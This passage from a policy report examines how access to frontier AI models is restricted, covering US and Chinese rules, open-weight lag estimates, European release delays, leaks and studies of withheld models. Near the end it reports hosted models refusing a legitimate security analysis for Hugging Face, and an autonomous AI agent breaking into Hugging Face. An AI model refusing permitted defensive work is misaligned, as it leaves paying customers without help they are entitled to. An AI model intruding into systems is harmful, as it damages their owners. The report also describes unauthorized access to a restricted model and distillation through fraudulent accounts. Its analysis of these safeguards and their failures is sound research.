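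On 4 August, officials showed the finished or nearly finished review framework to developers at the White House. The companies agreed to it, according to Fortune (2026), but the administration did not plan to publish it. Most public details come from unnamed sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They said the framework covered closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but did not clearly define either term. During the 30-day review, the developer would have to keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log who used it. The framework seemed likely to exclude many companies with less advanced systems.

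This definition is closer to the broad claim than the June order was, because it refers to state-of-the-art capability as well as danger. But it leaves out open-weight models, so a developer could publish the weights of an equally strong model without any review. The framework therefore adds restrictions to models that are already harder to get than downloadable ones. Later in August, The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* reported that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models.

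The White House framework for testing AI models was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the government to publish it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, pointed out that the companies that had read the rules were large, and that most open-source developers had not seen them. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described similar uncertainty about the trusted-partner scheme, although demand to join was high.

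The administration did not move towards formal licensing that autumn. On 30 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which focuses on independent audits and internal controls. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball took this to mean that the United States would keep relying on self-regulation.

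The government has still kept some say over individual users, because it and Anthropic jointly review applications for the highest tier of the company's security programme. This role is much narrower than the one CNBC's sources described. It is unclear whether Gold Eagle also controls other partner lists in late 2026.

### China's draft export controls

China proposed its own restrictions on 16 October 2026. The draft covers exports of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use one through a website, an app or an API.

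China's draft would control where the technology itself goes, but ordinary customers abroad could still use even China's strongest hosted model as easily as before. The US government did almost the opposite in its directive against Anthropic, which was an attempt to stop foreigners from using models that ran on their provider's computers.

The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or research papers, and would simplify licensing for other open-source exports. The exemption depends on whether a technology is public, not on how capable it is, so a strong model with published weights could be exempt while a weaker unpublished one is not. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

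The draft already has some effect. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect. But registration is much weaker than a ban, and the final list could differ from the draft.

### Whether the restrictions followed capability

The US restrictions in June applied to the newest and strongest models from two leading developers. This supports both the broad claim that the most capable models have the tightest access restrictions and the idea that access tightens as models improve. As far as the public record shows, however, the government treated later, stronger models less strictly, so the June restrictions do not establish a lasting trend.

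By November, anyone could buy GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2, both far stronger than the models the government had restricted in the summer. OpenAI had rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, a level Sol never reached. If officials were restricting models by capability, or even by cybersecurity skill alone, Astra was a more obvious model than Sol to limit to 20 approved customers.

The government may have come to trust the companies' safeguards between June and the autumn. It may also have reviewed the later models privately. A secret 30-day review would delay only the most capable closed models, and outsiders would not know that a restriction had delayed the launch.

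## What counts of many releases show

Most of the evidence so far comes from individual models, such as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6. Restricted models make news, while people soon forget models that simply went on sale, so the best-known cases may make restriction look more common than it is. Datasets covering dozens or hundreds of releases reduce this problem. Their main weakness is that they mostly record whether a developer published a model's weights and include much less information about which customers could use it.

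### The notable models of 2025

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* classifies 95 notable models from 2025 by type of access. The data come from Epoch AI, whose staff hand-pick models that advanced the state of the art, have historical significance or are highly cited. Developers offered 45 of the 95 through an API, the most common type of release. The second most common was publishing the weights with no limits on their use. The other models had weights with conditions attached, ran only in a hosted product without an API, were unreleased, or had unclear terms.

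API-only releases have risen steadily since 2020, which Stanford HAI describes as a shift towards controlled access. In these releases, developers control the weights but usually not who can become a customer. Epoch AI classifies GPT-5 as "API access", although OpenAI gave it to every ChatGPT user on the first day. The count is good evidence that developers often keep the weights of notable models private, but not that they turn many people away.

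Gated models are hard to identify in these figures because the "unreleased" category combines models that only their developer can use with models shared with selected partners. Mythos Preview would presumably go into this category, but the data date from 12 February 2026, nearly two months before Anthropic announced it.

A few companies also account for much of the sample. OpenAI produced 19 of the year's notable models, Google 12 and Alibaba 11, so a change in how one company releases its models can shift the totals. Stanford HAI also doesn't break down the types of access by capability. The 45 API models may well have been stronger on average than those with public weights, as the claim predicts, but the count alone can't confirm it.

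### Secrecy is not restriction

Stanford HAI concludes that "the most capable systems are also the least transparent". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose basic facts, such as the number of parameters or the size of the training dataset, for several of their most resource-intensive models. Across all 95 models, developers withheld the training code for 80 and made it open source for 4. In 2020, about as many models had open-source training code as had unreleased code.

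These findings concern disclosure, which is separate from access. Someone who downloads a model's weights can run and retrain it even if the developer never discloses what data it was trained on.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of disclosure, on subjects ranging from training data to how people use the models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40. New indicators and newly added companies may explain some of that fall, but companies scored in both years also fell, including Meta by 29 points and OpenAI by 14.

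DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of open-weight models, averaged only 30. They belonged to a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36, which implies an average of about 40 for the other four: Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The companies known for hosted flagship models therefore disclosed somewhat more than those known for releasing weights. But open developers aren't generally secretive, since IBM and AI21 Labs also publish weights and averaged 81. Strong models do tend to come with little documentation, but this doesn't indicate that they are hard to get.

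### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

A better test, at least for weights, is to compare the best model anyone can download with the best model of any kind. Epoch AI made this comparison in October 2025 using its general capability index. It found that since January 2023, open-weight models had taken an average of 3.5 months to catch up with the closed frontier (90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months). The average gap in scores was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14.

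The gap varied a lot over those years. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4. But the gap closed completely in the summer of 2024, when Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and reopened when OpenAI released o1-mini.

Epoch AI repeated the exercise for the period from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not better by a statistically significant margin. The average lag was four months, or six if the open-weight model had to score strictly higher than the closed one. The average difference in scores was 8 points (7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

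The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap is widening. Four months is well within the interval around the earlier estimate, and Epoch AI also changed its method, from averaging the lag across capability levels in October to averaging it across days in May.

The choice of tests makes a bigger difference. One analysis covers 17 benchmarks, nine with public questions and eight with mostly secret ones, each divided into score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart. It measures the lag between the first closed model to pass a threshold and the first open-weight model to do so. For example, DeepSeek-R1 passed several thresholds in January 2025 that OpenAI's o1-preview had passed in September 2024, a lag of about 4.3 months. Across roughly 110 such comparisons, open-weight models in mid-2026 were 4 to 6 months behind on the public tests and 8 to 10 months behind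 on the mostly secret ones.

Developers of open-weight models may be tuning them to the public tests, as Epoch AI suspects. If so, the private tests give the more realistic picture. But people who run private tests often reach open-weight models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and a faulty set-up there can lower the models' scores. So the estimate from private tests of how far open-weight models trail closed ones may be a little too high.

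*How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, finds smaller lags using the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. It tracks 324 open models on that index and measures the lag for the 23 that beat every earlier open model. The lag peaked near 10 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, then fell to between 2 and 3.5 months by mid-2026.

The 17 benchmarks suggest nearly the opposite history, with the gap smallest around January 2025 and growing since. The two histories differ partly because they start from different DeepSeek releases, V3 and R1, which came out less than a month apart. This evidence is not enough to establish either trend.

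According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier in cybersecurity in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 narrow tasks, on which GLM-5.2 was four months behind and DeepSeek V4-Pro was five. The seven-month figure comes from longer simulated attacks, which AISI treats as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for security work at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models.

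Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of 6 to 7 months in October, based on its separate security index. The top open-weight model by then was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI matched the open-weight models it studied to closed ones from February 2026 or earlier, before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 sharply raised the frontier. Its estimate therefore can't show how long open-weight models will take to reach that level.

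| Basis of the estimate | Period | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI, general index | January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| Nine public benchmarks | Mid-2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | Mid-2026 | 8 to 10 months |
| yaroslavvb, Artificial Analysis index | Mid-2026 | 2 to 3.5 months |
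| AISI, security tests | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, security index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

All of these estimates put open-weight models behind. The broad claim therefore holds for weights, since the public can't download the most capable models, but it doesn't hold for use. GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI offered through its API, had the highest score in Epoch AI's data from May 2026, at 159.4. The best-scoring model with public weights, Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6. Most models that companies keep internal have no score.

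### Open and closed models from the same developer

Differences between companies could explain the gap, as with Solaiman's chart, even if no company withheld a model for being too capable. Epoch AI roughly estimates that OpenAI used about seven times as much computing power to train GPT-5 as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro, which came out eight months later. The table therefore compares models from the same developer on the general index.

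| Developer | Open-weight model | Score | Hosted model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) | 140.8 | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 150.0 |
| Google | Gemma 2 27B (June 2024) | 122.9 | Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024) | 126.2 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B (July 2025) | 145.8 | Qwen3-Max (September 2025) | 144.9 |

OpenAI fits the claim best, because it published the weights of gpt-oss two days before it began selling a much stronger model whose weights it did not publish. Google's pair, from the October 2025 version of the index, also fits, but the difference is smaller. Google still publishes Gemma models alongside its hosted Gemini models, but the current difference is unknown because Epoch AI has no general score for Gemma 4, released in April 2026.

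Alibaba did not release the weights of Qwen3-Max, even though the model scored no higher than one the company had already published. Qwen3-Max's score has an uncertainty interval of 139.8 to 159.4, so it may have been the stronger model. In November 2026, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, again without releasing the weights, and claimed it rivalled models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026).

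Meta has become more restrictive as its models have improved. It published the weights of its Llama models up to Llama 4, which was released in April 2025, but Epoch AI lists Meta's much stronger Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available only through an API.

Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai are the main exceptions, because they publish the weights of their flagships. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and let customers use a hosted version immediately. Commey records that the weights followed eleven days later. Moonshot launched K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

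Counts of access types don't show when a developer limits a model's dangerous skills instead of access to it. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data for K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download, and that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%.

Z.ai took a third approach with GLM-5.3, announced on 14 August. The company had trained the model specifically to find security flaws, and it delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Customers could use the hosted model in the meantime, but only vetted security partners could use its most sensitive functions. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding,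 Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, who believed no Chinese lab had previously justified such a delay publicly on safety grounds.

GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 scored the same on Artificial Analysis's index in August, according to SemiAnalysis, and their developers delayed releasing the weights for similar lengths of time. But if Wagner is right, only Z.ai had publicly given safety as its reason. A short delay therefore doesn't by itself show that a developer considered its model dangerous.

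TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) reports that Z.ai published the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, as soon as it confirmed the model's identity on 27 August. Z.ai seems to have held back its stronger model, GLM-5.3, for longer, but the difference was small for someone who wanted to download both, because GLM-5.3's two-week delay was due to end the next day.

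The usefulness of published weights also depends on the hardware a person has. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year, which is a longer lag than most estimates for open-weight models in general.

Hosted versions partly make up for that, because people without the hardware can pay someone else to run the model. At advertised prices, one of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the closed models Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Price therefore also makes the weaker models easier to get for a user with little money.

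### Releases delayed in Europe

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, is the largest count of restrictions by location. It covers 375 language model releases by Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers checked whether each release reached the EU and the UK later than the United States, or not at all, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

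Companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Of the 68 cases, GovAI tentatively attributes 56 mainly to regulation, especially data-protection rules on training with personal data. Nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or limited language support.

Capability seems to have had little to do with delays and non-releases. The UK never waited for the model ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web app of Claude 3 Opus, but European developers got the API on the same day as American ones. Meta had the highest rate of delays and non-releases, at about 26% in the EU, although its models were often not the strongest. In April 2025, its Llama 4 Maverick scored about 11 points below OpenAI's o3. Features that handle images, audio or live video also seemed to face greater barriers than text.

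Only one top-ranked model was delayed, but few models have ever held that rank. If ten had, the overall EU rate of 11% would predict about one delay. GovAI's figures therefore suggest that top-ranked models were delayed no more often than others, but don't show that they were delayed less often.

Delays generally became less common over the eight years, even as the models became much stronger. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in either market. This is evidence against the idea that access tightens as models improve, at least for restrictions based on location.

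GovAI measures delays relative to the American release, so its method can't detect a restriction that applies equally in the United States. GPT-2's nine-month wait, for example, was the same in Europe and the United States. GovAI mentions trusted-access releases such as Mythos separately. It also suggests that US national security concerns, like those behind the June export controls, may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

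### How long the public waited

There is no similar count of how long frontier models take to go from announcement to general availability. The table lists thirteen cases, five of them from Commey, and separates waits for access to a hosted model from waits for the release of weights.

| Type of access | Model | Announced | Days until general availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted | GPT-3 | June 2020 | 525 |
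| Hosted | o3 | December 2024 | 117 |
| Hosted | GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 |
| Hosted | Mythos Preview, until Fable 5 | April 2026 | 63 |
| Hosted | GPT-5.6 | June 2026 | 13 |
| Hosted | Gemini 4 Argon | September 2026 | 13, if the reported date is right |
| Weights | GPT-2, largest version | February 2019 | 264 |
| Weights | Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | 0 |
| Weights | DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 0 |
| Weights | gpt-oss | August 2025 | 0 |
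| Weights | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 11 |
| Weights | GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | About 14, as planned |
| Weights | Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | 12 |

Most of the hosted models are in the table because they had a notable delay, so the apparent trends toward shorter waits for hosted models and longer waits for Chinese weights may not hold more generally. Epoch AI lists the same announcement and release date for many other hosted models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and adding all of those could bring the typical wait down to zero. Commey similarly notes that his five cases can't show how common each release path is, because he chose them to illustrate different paths.

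The developer also chooses when to announce a model, which affects the measured wait before release. If OpenAI had said nothing about o3 until its release in April 2025, the wait would have been zero, although customers would have got the model on the same day. A long wait can therefore reflect an early announcement as much as a cautious release.

Mythos Preview never went on general sale, so its 63 days are counted until Anthropic released a different model with stronger safeguards. Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Cyber are missing from the table because they are still restricted and have no final number of days. Omitting unfinished waits makes restrictions look shorter than they are, and the models with the tightest access are the most likely to be left out.

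Commey recommends recording four dates for every model: when it was announced, when hosted access began, when its weights were published, and when a particular kind of user could run it. With those dates and a capability score for every frontier release, researchers could test whether stronger models take longer to reach the public. They can't settle that question with the thirteen cases. The two longest waits were for GPT-2 and GPT-3, the weakest models in the table, and both models came from one company in its early years.

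## Leaks, unauthorised access and how well restrictions hold

Some people use a model without permission before its public release, and others find or build something comparable while they wait. Both matter to the claim that the most capable models have the tightest access restrictions, because strict rules have little effect if the people they exclude have the capability anyway.

People use the word "leak" for four different events. Someone may obtain a model's weights, and can then run and alter the model indefinitely. Someone may use a hosted model without permission, but only until the provider cuts them off. Information about a model, such as a draft announcement, may get out without giving anyone access to the model. Or a rival may train its own model on a hosted model's answers, which is called distillation. This gives the rival's model some of the original's skills without giving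 the rival the original model.

### Leaked weights

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models of up to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied. About a week later, someone posted the files publicly. In Meta's tests, the 13-billion-parameter version had beaten GPT-3, a model more than ten times its size, on most benchmarks, so the leak gave the public a much better downloadable model than it had before. But LLaMA was not the strongest model available for long, if it ever was, because ChatGPT was already free to use and OpenAI began selling access to GPT-4 less than two weeks after the leak.

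In late January 2024, an anonymous user posted the weights of a model called "miqu". Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that an employee of one of its early-access customers had leaked it. He described miqu as a compressed copy of an old model. Mistral had made that model, he said, by retraining Llama 2, whose weights anyone could already download. GPT-4, which had been on sale for ten months, was still stronger than miqu.

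With both LLaMA and miqu, the developer had given outsiders a copy of the files, and someone passed them on. Solaiman had called gated downloads unreliable for this reason. Developers of the strongest closed models now rarely give outsiders the weights, so those models have mostly avoided this kind of leak. Anthropic's Glasswing partners, for example, never received the weights of Mythos Preview.

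No leak of a top-ranked model's weights is publicly known. This is fairly strong evidence that none have been posted online, since thousands of people would notice the files. It is much weaker evidence that none have been stolen, because a government that stole weights would have every reason to keep quiet.

### Two Mythos incidents

Claude Mythos became public knowledge before Anthropic announced it. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 26 March that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a data store that anyone could search. One was a draft blog post that described the model as "by far the most powerful AI model we've ever developed". Anthropic blamed human error in setting up its publishing system and closed the store to the public.

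The leak revealed that the model existed but did not give anyone access to it. The leaked draft already set out a plan to start with a small group of organisations, so that they could strengthen their software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic therefore did not plan the restricted release in response to the publicity.

A few days later, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of its coding tool, Claude Code, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*. This leak did not include model weights either. Two such mistakes within a week suggest that the company was careless with documents and code, but they are little evidence of how well it protected the models themselves.

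The more serious incident began on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private Discord chat, one of whom worked for an Anthropic contractor, started using the model that day. The group kept using it, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published its story about two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. It had found no evidence that its core systems were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*.

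This is the clearest known failure of a restriction on a leading model. A chat group got into Mythos Preview on the first day, even though Anthropic had chosen its partners for their role in protecting important software. But only a handful of people got in, and because the model was hosted, Anthropic could cut off their access once it found them. Nearly everyone else without approval still had no access.

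David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also inferred that China must already have got in. His first point is reasonable, and it implies that a restriction becomes harder to enforce as a programme grows, as Glasswing did in June. The second is a guess that may be right, but access by a chat group that included a contractor is weak evidence that Chinese intelligence got in too.

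### Copying by training on a model's answers

Distillation here means training a weaker model to predict a stronger model's outputs, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but the dispute is about rivals doing it without permission. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, but in 2026 it accused several Chinese developers of using the model on a huge scale.

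| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | Date of accusation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | February 2026 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | February 2026 |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | June 2026 |

The February figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which attributes them to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic made the accusation against Alibaba in a letter to two US senators. It wrote that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Freifeld's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters.

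Anthropic made these attributions itself, from data about the requests and accounts, and used them to argue for stricter export controls on chips. But in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused the same four companies, along with StepFun and Z.ai, in a joint advisory on distillation. The agencies said the firms had also copied from versions of GPT, Gemini and Grok.

If the accusations are true, Anthropic's regional ban failed badly. But the ban covers all of its models, including the weaker ones, and the firms probably did not copy its most restricted model. The Alibaba campaign ended four days before Fable 5 went on sale, when Glasswing was still the only authorised way to use a Mythos-class model. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a second-hand summary, lists Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, both then on general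 sale, as the targets of one Alibaba campaign.

Rivals seem to copy the best model they can reach. Anthropic said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A rival that needs millions of answers can get them much more easily from a publicly sold model than from one with a few dozen approved users. The access limits on Mythos Preview therefore probably held better than the regional ban on Opus, which fits the claim that the strongest models are the hardest to get.

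How much a copier gains is disputed. The three US agencies say that distillation forms "the core" of the Chinese companies' development strategy. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that a stronger model's answers are a very efficient way to start a new model on reasoning, but argues that Chinese labs would not slow down much without them. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* similarly argues that restricting access to Mythos or Fable would be a temporary setback, worse for independent labs than for big technology companies with plenty of their own data.

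Counts of exchanges can't settle this, because they measure how much data a company collected, not how much its model improved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) also notes that the disclosures don't quantify the role of distillation in China's AI sector. Anthropic's new defences may provide a better test. On 12 October, its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that they had cut the data that copiers harvest by around 90 to 99%. If copying is the core of the Chinese strategy, the accused companies' models should fall further behind over the next year. If they don't, the sceptics are probably right, unless the companies have switched to another American developer's model.

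US export law does not close this gap. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, quotes Kevin Wolf, a former official in charge of export controls, who said that "querying it through an API is not exporting the model". The June directive cut foreigners off from only two hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would extend export controls to technology that foreign entities reach through cloud services. But the fraudulent accounts already broke Anthropic's terms, and a new law would add penalties without making such accounts easier to spot.

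### What firms without Mythos Preview lacked

Leaks and copying involve people who tried to get round a restriction, but most excluded organisations presumably did not try and used the tools they already had. If those tools were nearly as good as Mythos Preview, the restriction made little difference, however strict it was. Mosk tested this in a November 2026 study of Project Glasswing by counting the software flaws that companies publicly disclosed.

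The study compares 13 companies and organisations with access (the twelve launch partners and IBM) with 267 Chinese firms from October 2025 to September 2026. Chinese firms are a useful comparison because Anthropic's terms barred them throughout, whereas many other outsiders may have joined in June. They also make similar products, such as phones, routers and operating systems. Mosk estimated

log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access

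where N is the number of flaws disclosed in a firm's products in a month, and access equals 1 for a Glasswing firm once it has the model and 0 otherwise. The firm effect allows for the fact that some firms always disclose more than others, and the month effect for changes that affect everyone. What remains, β, is how much more the Glasswing firms' disclosures grew than the Chinese firms' did.

Mosk estimates β at 0.784, which means that disclosures rose to about 2.2 times the level expected without access. That is about 36 extra flaws per firm each month, on top of an earlier average of 29. The increase was largest for high-impact flaws, which rose about two and a half times. When Mosk repeated the calculation with a made-up launch date one year earlier, he found no effect.

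The excluded firms had their own AI tools, including Chinese models, but these were much weaker. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 on ExploitBench, compared with 57.2 for Mythos Preview. Mosk's comparison is therefore between Mythos Preview and the best alternative these firms could use, which is the comparison that shows whether a restriction is effective. By this measure, the Chinese firms were denied a more capable model.

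The comparison has weaknesses. The Chinese firms are much smaller, and the 27 that Mosk identified by name averaged only five disclosures a month. Chinese law requires vendors to report flaws to a government ministry and limits what they can share abroad, although Mosk found no sign that disclosure practice changed around the launch. Anthropic was also paying for its partners' searches, which may explain some of the increase. Disclosed flaws are only a fraction of those that firms find.

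Compared with 26 large companies outside China, the increase was much smaller, about 40%, and only marginally significant on the usual test. Mosk ended that comparison in May because some of the 26 may have received access in June. The lead over Chinese firms was also modest in the first two months and grew later, so the shorter period probably explains much of the difference. But big Western companies could also buy Opus and GPT-5.5, which the Chinese firms could not, and these better substitutes may explain some of the difference.

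Glasswing had also left out independent security researchers. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers whom companies had credited with finding at least one flaw in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there than researchers who had not worked on it. They also reported about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms, and were as likely as before to be active in a given month.

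The loss was small in absolute terms, at about one flaw every two years even for the researchers who had concentrated on Glasswing firms. Part of it may continue a decline that began before the launch. Mosk attributes the loss to companies with Mythos finding the flaws themselves, which led outsiders to move to code where they had less competition. On this account, the researchers kept working despite the restriction, but on different code.

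Another of Mosk's results suggests that outsiders could partly keep up. Flaws found by the Glasswing firms' own teams rose eightfold, from about 4 to 32 per firm each month, but reports from outside also roughly tripled. Most of the outside increase came from people and teams with no credits in 2024. Some of them may have worked for other Glasswing members, since a flaw that one partner finds in another's code counts as an outside report. The rest must have used something other than Mythos, probably the public models of spring 2026.

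Mosk also found that before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' disclosed flaws before disclosure or within a month after it. After the launch, that share fell by about two thirds relative to Chinese firms, because the Glasswing firms disclosed many more flaws that nobody was attacking. The number of exploited flaws, about 6.5 a month for the group, did not change relative to the large non-Chinese firms, so the fall does not show that the restriction kept attackers behind.

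Mosk calls the fall in the share suggestive rather than established. His data rule out a doubling in the number of exploited flaws, but not a moderate change in either direction. They also can't show whether attackers had a model as good as Mythos Preview, since attackers might have used one on other targets.

### A model of who withholding delays

Commey models effective restriction mathematically. When a developer withholds a model, each excluded group looks for a substitute, which could be a rival's model, a stolen or copied one, or one that the group builds itself. The time this takes is random and averages 1/λ years, where λ is the rate at which the group succeeds. If a group has several independent routes, their rates add. A company that can both copy a hosted model and develop its own therefore has a higher λ than one that can only develop its own.

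Commey then calculates how much access a group can expect over time, giving less weight to later years. With a discount rate of ρ, having the capability from the first day onwards is worth 1/ρ. A group that has to wait gets, on average, the fraction λ/(λ + ρ) of that, so its discounted access is

A = λ / [ρ(λ + ρ)]

Commey's baseline sets λ at 0.95 for capable adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, and at 0.70 for defenders spread across many organisations. The table uses an illustrative discount rate of 0.1, so immediate access would be worth 10.

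| Group | λ | Average wait | Discounted access | Lost by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable adversaries | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 9.05 | 0.95 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 8.75 | 1.25 |

In Commey's example, withholding harms the defenders more than the adversaries it is aimed at, because the adversaries find a substitute sooner. Commey's own discount rate of 0.35 lowers the two figures to 2.09 and 1.90 but doesn't change their order. The group that finds a substitute sooner loses less at any positive discount rate. But the values of λ are assumptions that nobody has measured, so the example shows how a restriction could backfire, but it doesn't show that the one on Mythos Preview did.

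It also doesn't show that release would be better. Release would raise both groups to 10, so adversaries would gain 0.95 and defenders 1.25. Release would therefore do net harm if a unit of access lets adversaries cause more than about 1.3 times as much harm as it lets defenders prevent. The table also leaves out casual attackers, who lack the skill or money to find a substitute. Their λ is close to zero, so release would give them almost the full 10. Published weights also can't be recalled if release turns out to be a mistake.

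Commey includes these effects in a larger model that compares four policies. With his baseline numbers, the best policy is to give selected defenders a head start and then publish the weights with safeguards. Publishing them immediately with safeguards is a close second, and keeping the model restricted is third. When he tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions, permanent restriction was best in 18% of them. That share fell to 8% when he narrowed their ranges and rose to 32% when he widened them, so the ranking depends heavily on guessed numbers.

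A head start only helps if defenders finish their work in time. Commey gives the probability that a selected defender has protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If deploying the protection takes about five months on average, as in his baseline, that probability is about 70% with a one-year head start and about a third with a two-month one.

Fixing flaws may be harder than finding them. Mosk found that companies repaired reported flaws as quickly as before, despite the extra disclosures. But he also cites Anthropic's statement that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month and had not yet disclosed most of them. Finding a flaw does not protect users until it is fixed.

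### How far nominal and effective restriction agree

Access restrictions have held best for the weights of the strongest models, which, as far as outsiders know, have stayed with their developers. Restrictions on the use of Mythos Preview also held fairly well in its first months. A chat group gained unauthorised access, but firms that obeyed the rules, or couldn't get around them, fell measurably behind those with access.

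Capability and restriction match less well when the restriction is meant to withhold a capability rather than one particular model, because the rules around a model can stay in force long after other models have caught up with it. By August 2026, several publicly released models could, with their filters off, complete the corporate attack simulation that had set Mythos Preview apart in April, and open-weight models were only months behind.

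People who are allowed to use a model can still find that it won't do what they need. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Commey recounts that the company's staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker with leading commercial models, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, which they ran on their own systems.

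Hugging Face was a paying customer with an urgent and legitimate request, but the hosted models were useless for that task. The company did not name the models, and one incident can't show how often this happens. Still, it illustrates how safeguards on a model on general sale can restrict a defender, while a weaker model with public weights completes the task.

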